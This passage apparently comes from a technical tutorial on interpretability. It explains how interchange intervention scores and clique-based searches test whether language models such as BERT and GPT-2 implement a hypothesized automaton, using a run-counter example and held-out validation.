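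Another measure from Beckers and colleagues counts only serious errors, those of at least a chosen size. Suppose the error is the difference between the network's count and the predicted count, and an error of 2 or more is serious. The network whose count stops at 2 never makes a serious error, while the network that treats all nonzero states as 1 makes a serious error whenever the source is in state 3. But if the count controls an alarm that should sound only in state 3, the first network's error of 1 means the alarm never sounds. Beckers and colleagues leave the choice of distance open because it depends on the purpose of the model.

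### For and against a single average

Researchers often compare many hypotheses at many sites, which is much easier with a single score for each hypothesis at each site. Pîslar and colleagues tested seven hypotheses about how GPT-2 small adds three numbers, X, Y and Z, at each of its 12 layers. The early layers kept the three numbers separate, and by layer 11 only the complete sum remained. In the layers between, the hypothesis that the network had already added X and Y scored higher than the hypotheses for the other two partial sums. This makes sense because GPT-2 reads from left to right and can use X, but not Z, when it processes Y. None of the partial sums fitted perfectly, but comparing their scores still suggested the order in which the network combines the numbers.

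Such a ranking may depend on the choice of input pairs, as it does for the faulty run counters, so the experimenter can report scores under both schemes. IIA is a weighted average, so if one hypothesis scores higher under both schemes, it also scores higher under any mixture of them. If the order reverses between schemes, neither hypothesis is better in general.

A more serious objection is that the average tends to be higher for hypotheses that specify less internal structure. The trivial complete-sum hypothesis, for example, never scored below 1. Pîslar and colleagues therefore report both a hypothesis's score and its strength, which is the share of inputs for which it specifies some internal structure. Researchers can then see the trade-off, but they still have to decide how much accuracy to give up for a more informative hypothesis.

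The average also does not show why some swaps fail. Pîslar and colleagues conclude from the intermediate scores in the middle layers that each layer represents different quantities for different inputs. That is plausible, but such scores could also come from noise, or from a layer that holds part of X + Y for every input. To support their conclusion, an experimenter would need to show that the swaps succeed consistently for some inputs and fail for others.

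One defense of imperfect scores is that a hypothesis that fits exactly isn't always a better explanation. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* considers a network that compares pairs of objects correctly except for one pair, which it wrongly treats as equal. An algorithm with that exception built in would fit perfectly. But the simpler algorithm without it may predict more about new cases, and it lets us describe the exception as a mistake by the network.

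An exact fit can require many more states. Suppose a network matches the four-state run counter except that it outputs 1 instead of 2 after the string babaa. An automaton that reproduces this error also has to track whether the input so far matches the beginning of babaa, which takes six extra states, for a total of ten. The four-state counter is clearly the more useful description, even though it gets that one output wrong.

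This defence works well for rare, isolated errors. It is less convincing for a network that treats all nonzero states as 1, because a two-state automaton describes that network exactly. This automaton is both simpler and more accurate than the original four-state hypothesis, so there is no reason to keep that hypothesis and treat its failures as the network's mistakes.

### Why 0.75 is not three quarters of the automaton

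With uniform state pairs, the network whose count stops at 2 scores 0.75 and has three of the run counter's four states. These fractions match only if swaps from each source state either always succeed or always fail. The score is then the share of source states that the swap transfers correctly. If the experimenter also tests every cell equally often, the only possible scores for a four-state automaton are 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, so a score of 0.70 would mean that swaps from at least one source state succeed only some of the time.

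Even when the conditions hold, the score measures only one aspect of the automaton. The same network gets six of the eight transitions right, but under the alarm readout it would miss every alarm. The parts of an automaton also depend on each other, so counting how many are present isn't enough. For example, the run counter can reach states 2 and 3 only through state 1, so removing state 1 would cut off the other two.

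A partial score doesn't show what share of the state's information a site carries. Five objects have 120 permutations, so identifying one takes log₂ 120, or about 6.9 bits, of which parity accounts for one. A site that carries everything except parity holds about 86% of the information but scores 0.5. A site that carries only parity holds the other 14% and scores 1/60, or about 0.017, because a swap succeeds only when the rest of the base's state already matches the source's. With three objects, a site that carries everything except parity also scores 0.5 but holds only 61% of the information.

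Every state in the noisy network transfers only some of the time, so a score of 0.75 does not mean that the network implements three quarters of the automaton and fails on the rest.

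## Finding the part of the automaton that is implemented

An average score does not show which part of an automaton a network implements, but the pattern of successes and failures sometimes does. If swaps fail mainly for certain inputs or states, the experimenter can set those aside and check whether the hypothesis fits the rest. The remaining part must also work as an automaton, because a symbol read in one of its states may lead to a state that the network does not have.

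### The largest set without a failed swap

In *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) looked for large sets of inputs on which every swap succeeds. They fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The two sentences differ in one word, such as "plants" and "flowers". The hypothesized algorithm stores which of the two words is more general and reverses the answer if the sentences contain "not". For example, someone who is holding flowers is holding plants, but someone who is not holding plants is not holding flowers.

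At one site, they ran a swap for every ordered pair of their 2,678 examples, about 7 million in total, and represented the results as a graph. Each input is a node, and an edge joins two inputs if the swaps between them succeed in both directions. A *clique* is a set of nodes in which every pair is joined by an edge, so the algorithm fits the network perfectly on a clique. Because no known method finds the largest clique quickly in every graph, they used a greedy search, which first removed the inputs with the fewest successful active swaps, then those with the fewest edges, until only a clique remained. The search found cliques of 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples.

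If the swaps had made BERT's answers random, a clique of more than 20 examples would have been extremely unlikely. But in a network that always answers correctly, an idle site would produce a much larger clique, because it passes every swap between inputs with the same value of the variable. Each pair of sentences occurs in both orders, so each value occurs in half of the examples, and this clique would contain 1,339 examples. Geiger, Richardson and Potts therefore accepted only cliques that contain both values.

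In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) applied the method to harder sentences with words such as "every" and "no". They sampled 1,000 examples that the network answered correctly and looked for the largest clique with at least one active pair. For the relation between the two sentences' object phrases, the largest clique had 383 examples in BERT and seven in a recurrent network that did much worse on the task. They also tried 22 variants of the variable, which added one word to the comparison or left out one or two. None produced a larger clique, although one produced a clique of 372.

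One active pair is a weak requirement, since a clique of 383 could contain 382 inputs with one value and one with another. The method can also be too strict, because one failed swap keeps two inputs out of the same clique. Suppose each swap among 1,000 inputs succeeds independently with probability 0.99. Two inputs then have an edge with probability 0.99², or about 0.98, and the largest clique will almost certainly contain fewer than 240 inputs, so a 1% failure rate would exclude more than three quarters of the 1,000.

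### Counting states instead of inputs

On the run counter, the largest clique often consists of inputs in state 0. Swaps between these inputs are same-state pairs, which an idle site also passes, so the clique proves almost nothing even if it contains 80% of all inputs. These are the cliques for several networks under the state readout, with an empty continuation and ordinary inputs:

| Network | States that form cliques | Inputs in the largest clique | Most states in one clique |
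|---|---|---|---|
| Idle site | 0; 1; 2; 3 | 80% | 1 |
| Outputs the larger copy | 0; 1; 2; 3 | 80% | 1 |
| Follows the base in state 0 | 0; 1, 2 and 3 | 80% | 3 |
| Count stops at 2 | 0, 1 and 2 | 99.2% | 3 |
| State 3 in a separate flag | 0, 1 and 2; 3 | 99.2% | 3 |

A search for the largest clique would miss the third network's most informative clique, which contains only 20% of the inputs but distinguishes three states. The second network looks the same as an idle site because an edge requires swaps to succeed in both directions, and this network's swaps succeed only from a lower state to a higher one.

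The experimenter should therefore count the states that a clique distinguishes. Two states count only if the clique contains active swaps between them. Under the alarm readout with an empty continuation, all inputs in states 0, 1 and 2 fall into one clique at an idle site, but no swap in that clique should change the output.

Searching by state is also much easier than searching by input, because four states have only 15 non-empty subsets and the experimenter can check all of them against the pair matrix. But the graph of inputs can show patterns that the pair matrix hides by averaging. For example, the network that stores the position of the last b passes swaps between prefixes of equal length and fails most others. With inputs divided equally among eight lengths, each length forms a clique containing about an eighth of the inputs. The network distinguishes all four states within each clique,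 so it has the complete automaton but encodes it differently at each length.

### Different hypotheses for different inputs

Pîslar and colleagues allow some swaps to fail and let different hypotheses describe different inputs. For each hypothesis they build an *evaluation graph*, in which the edge between two inputs has weight 1 if swaps succeed in both directions, 0.5 if they succeed in one, and 0 if they succeed in neither. The IIA of a set of inputs, excluding swaps of an input into itself, is the average edge weight over all pairs in the set. The network that outputs the larger copy, which looked idle in the table above, has edges of weight 0.5 between all its states.

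The experimenter chooses a minimum IIA, which sets how faithful each hypothesis must be. For each hypothesis, a greedy algorithm sorts the inputs from most to least connected and adds them to a set in that order while the set's IIA stays above the minimum. The algorithm assigns the largest set to its hypothesis, then repeats the search on the remaining inputs until it can't assign any more this way. It assigns the leftover inputs to the trivial hypothesis, which specifies only the final output.

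The result is a *combined causal model*. For the sum of three numbers, it might add X and Y first when X is at most 3, add Y and Z first when X is between 4 and 6, and leave the intermediate steps unspecified when X is larger. Its strength is the share of inputs assigned to a non-trivial hypothesis. In a small worked example with eight inputs and a minimum IIA of 0.4, one hypothesis covers five inputs with an IIA of 0.45, and a second hypothesis cannot cover any of the other three, so the strength is 5/8. Assigning all eight inputs to the first hypothesis would raise the strength to 1 but lower the IIA to 0.29.

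Combining hypotheses made a large difference in the experiment on logical formulas, where no single hypothesis passed every swap on more than half of the 64 inputs. At layer 10, combining a hypothesis about the formula's first truth value with one about that value after its optional negation covered 75% of the inputs without a failed swap. A different combination covered 88%. At a minimum IIA of 0.8, combining hypotheses no longer helped, because each one covered all the inputs alone.

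The 75% is weak evidence because an idle site could reach it too. If the variable is the first truth value after its optional negation, two inputs at an idle site have an edge when they share that value or when neither answer depends on it. The largest clique then contains 32 of the 64 inputs. The second hypothesis can cover half of the remaining 32, for a total of 48, or 75%. The same arithmetic limits the other combination to 75% at an idle site, so its 88% is better evidence.

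Combining hypotheses leaves a further gap for an automaton, because the score covers only swaps between inputs assigned to the same hypothesis. For the network that follows the base in state 0, one hypothesis could cover all inputs in state 0 and another all inputs in the other three states, with a strength of 1 and no failures. But the run counter moves between these two groups whenever an a follows a b or a b follows an a, so a combined model of an automaton should also predict what happens when the source is in one group and the base is in the other.

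### Bucketing

Li and colleagues, in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, turn the search for cliques into a procedure with four steps:

1. Choose a task and keep the inputs that the network answers correctly.
2. Find a site and an alignment for the hypothesized variable, for example with DAS.
3. Build the graph and look for *near-cliques*, sets in which at least 98% of the pairs have an edge. The search starts separately from each of the ten most connected inputs and keeps adding the input that leaves the largest share of pairs connected. The largest near-clique becomes one group, or bucket, and the search continues on the other inputs.
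4. Train a classifier to predict an input's group from its features, and test the classifier on new inputs.

Allowing a few missing edges makes the search much less sensitive to occasional failed swaps. If each swap succeeds with probability 0.99, about 98% of pairs have an edge, so a near-clique can include almost all of the 1,000 inputs, compared with fewer than 240 for a strict clique.

But the same tolerance can hide a rare state. With ordinary inputs, the network that stores state 3 in a separate flag fails only 1.6% of its swaps, so the full set of inputs passes as a near-clique. If the experimenter instead draws equal numbers of inputs from each state, only 62.5% of pairs have an edge and the search finds the missing state.

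#### A logical formula

In the first of three experiments, Li and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 small to evaluate "(A and B) or C", where A, B and C each compare two symbols in the input. They deliberately started with an incomplete hypothesis, whose only variable was the final answer. This hypothesis had an IIA of about 0.78 at a site in layer 7.

The inputs fell into two groups. In one group, "A and B" was false, so the answer depended only on C. In the other, "A and B" was true, so the answer was true whatever C was. Swaps succeeded within each group but often failed between them. This suggests that the site holds C instead of the final answer. If A, B and C are each true half the time, a site that held only C would have an IIA of 0.81, close to the measured value.

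Li and colleagues then added "A and B" as a variable and repeated the procedure at an earlier site, where the grouping showed that A was a separate component. In two rounds, they recovered the formula's structure, starting from a hypothesis that contained only its answer.

The first group in the first round is better evidence than the second. It contains inputs with both answers, so its successes include active swaps. Every input in the second group has the same answer, so an idle site would pass all swaps there. The informative result is the contrast between the successes within the first group and the failures between groups.

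#### Positions in a list

In the second experiment, Gemma-2-2B-Instruct read ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and answered a question such as who filled the cup. The hypothesis was that the model stores the position of the relevant statement in the list. Only 24% of input pairs had an edge. The near-clique consisted mainly of questions about positions 0, 1, 2 and 9, while questions about the middle positions were outside it.

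This group distinguishes four values of the variable, which makes it much stronger evidence than a group with only one value. It also accounts for most of the edges. If the ten positions were equally common, perfect swaps among four of them would connect 16% of all pairs, and same-position swaps among the other six would add 6%, for a total of 22%.

A classifier that used only the position selected new inputs on which the IIA was 90%. A second classifier raised the IIA to 98% by using features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activity down into many components, only a few of which are active at once. Position therefore explains most of the failures, but not all.

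#### Languages of cities

The third experiment, on cities, had an overall IIA of 14.3%. Only about 10% of pairs had an edge. The English-speaking and Spanish-speaking groups each contain a single value of the variable, so neither group distinguishes any values.

A classifier predicted the group of new cities with 90% accuracy, which Li and colleagues take to confirm that the model's activity encodes the grouping. But a classifier that recognized a city's language could be just as accurate, even if the swapped subspace had no effect on the answer. The fourth step can show that a boundary applies to new inputs, but it doesn't make same-value swaps evidence that the network uses the site.

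### When a set of states is a smaller automaton

Suppose the swaps work for some states of an automaton and fail for the others. Let K be the set of states for which they work. K is a working automaton only if no symbol leads out of it:

δ(q, x) is in K for every state q in K and every symbol x

A set with this property is called *closed*. The run counter's only non-empty closed set is the set of all four states, because reading b leads to state 0 from any state, and repeated a's then lead to 1, 2 and 3. In general, a closed set that contains the start state also contains every state reachable from it, so the experimenter cannot drop a reachable state without also restricting the inputs.

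For example, states 0, 1 and 2 are enough for strings that never contain three a's in a row. On ordinary inputs, the first run of three a's ends after 155 symbols on average. A claim that the network implements "the first three states" is therefore correct only until then, unless it also covers what happens afterwards.

The experimenter can extend the claim by replacing state 3 with a state called "no prediction". An a takes the automaton from state 2 to "no prediction" and keeps it there, while a b returns it to state 0. This automaton specifies the state at 99.2% of ordinary positions. It still requires the network to return to state 0 when it reads a b after aaa, so the experimenter has to test that transition.

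### When merged states are a smaller automaton

Merging states does not require any restriction on the inputs, but it works only if every symbol keeps merged states together. Each row of this table merges the listed states and keeps the others separate:

| Merged states | Where a leads | Where b leads | Working automaton |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 2, 3 and 3, all in the group | 0 | Yes |
| 2 and 3 | 3 and 3, both in the group | 0 | Yes |
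| 1 and 2 | 2 in the group, 3 outside it | 0 | No |

If a site gives states 1 and 2 the same code, that code does not determine the next state when the network reads an a. A network that still answers correctly must keep the missing information elsewhere, for example at earlier positions. The experimenter can look for it there or split the group until each group and input symbol determine the next group. Splitting 1 from 2 restores the four-state counter, so in this case no smaller automaton preserves the observed grouping.

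The outputs must also fit the grouping. If the experimenter merges states 1, 2 and 3 under the state readout, the new output is "zero" or "not zero". The alarm readout does not allow this merge, because state 3 sets off the alarm and states 1 and 2 do not.

A merger can pass these checks and still leave very little of the original automaton. Merging 1, 2 and 3 into one state makes the current state depend only on the latest symbol. Both remaining states then lead to the same state on any further symbol, so the automaton needs no memory of earlier symbols. Merging only 2 and 3 leaves an automaton that still has to count. For example, with the continuation a, state 0 leads to 1 and state 1 leads to "2 or more".

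The experimenter can score a network against each of the run counter's four valid groupings, the counters that stop at 3, 2, 1 and 0, by merging its outputs in the same way. Against the counter that stops at 2, for example, outputs 2 and 3 both count as "2 or more". The scores below use an empty continuation and make all 16 pairs of original states equally likely:

| Network | Stops at 3 | Stops at 2 | Stops at 1 | Stops at 0 |
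|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete run counter | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Count stops at 2 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All nonzero states treated as 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Follows the base in state 0 | 0.8125 | 0.8125 | 0.8125 | 1 |
| Idle site | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.625 | 1 |

A network that implements the four-state counter also passes every test for the smaller counters, so a perfect score against a merged automaton does not show that the network fails to distinguish the merged states. The experimenter should report the largest counter that the network passes and its score on the next larger one. The fourth network passes none of the counters that distinguish any states, even though it scores highest of the three faulty networks on the four-state counter. Merging states cannot repair its fault, which depends on the base state. Of the five kinds of partial implementation, merging describes only missing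 and merged states.

The idle site's score rises as the automaton gets smaller. A score of 0.7 is far above the idle site's score for the four-state counter but close to it for the two-state one, so the experimenter should recalculate the idle site's score after each merger. A score of 1 for the counter that stops at 0 is not evidence of implementation, because that automaton has only one state and one output.

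### Testing the smaller automaton on fresh pairs

Searching for a region where swaps succeed raises the region's score even if the region has no real significance. Suppose 40 inputs have no structure, and each swap succeeds independently with probability 0.75. A set of eight inputs has 56 swaps between different inputs. If the experimenter picks one set in advance, the probability that all 56 succeed is about one in ten million. But there are nearly 77 million sets of eight, so about eight of them are expected to have a perfect score. A search that finds one will give an IIA of 1, even though swaps between fresh inputs will succeed only 75% of the time.

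Choosing states instead of inputs reduces this problem but does not remove it. The run counter has six pairs of different states, and each pair gets 60 swaps, 30 in each direction. If the true success rate is 0.75 for every pair, the highest of the six measured rates averages about 0.82. Choosing the best site or the best hypothesis has a similar effect. In the 2020 experiment, the researchers ran some of the swaps at 36 sites, then chose the site whose graph had the most clustering. In the 2021 experiment, they reported the largest clique from dozens of sites for each variable.

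To get an unbiased score, the experimenter should separate the data used to find the smaller automaton from the data used to test it:

1. Divide the prefixes into two sets before running any swaps, with every state in both sets. Use the first set to train the alignment, choose the site and decide which states to merge or drop.
2. Check that the remaining states are closed or that the merged states move together.
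3. Write down the smaller automaton, its outputs and a rule for which inputs it covers. The rule must depend only on the input, such as "prefixes of up to 19 symbols" or "strings without aaa".
4. Run swaps between prefixes from the second set. Draw the smaller automaton's states equally often, and within each merged state draw the original states equally often.
5. Include continuations that separate the remaining states and test their transitions. Report the score with its new idle-site baseline and the share of inputs that the rule covers.

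The new pairs need new prefixes for both base and source, because repeating the old swaps would only reproduce the old results. If an old source is paired with a new base, a peculiarity of that source can still raise the score.

The rule in step 3 prevents the experimenter from dropping fresh inputs because their swaps fail, which can raise the score to 1 whatever the network does. A classifier trained on the first set avoids this problem if it assigns each fresh input to a group before the experimenter runs any swaps with that input. For an automaton, useful features include the current state, the prefix length and the number of a's since the last b. A rule based on these features also shows when an ordinary input will leave the region, which a classifier based on the network's activity may not.

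If the fresh score is much lower than the original one, the experimenter may want to adjust the region and try again. Each adjustment is chosen using the second set of prefixes, so the final version needs a third set that was not used in the search. This is easy with an automaton, because the prefix sampler can generate new strings for any reachable state.
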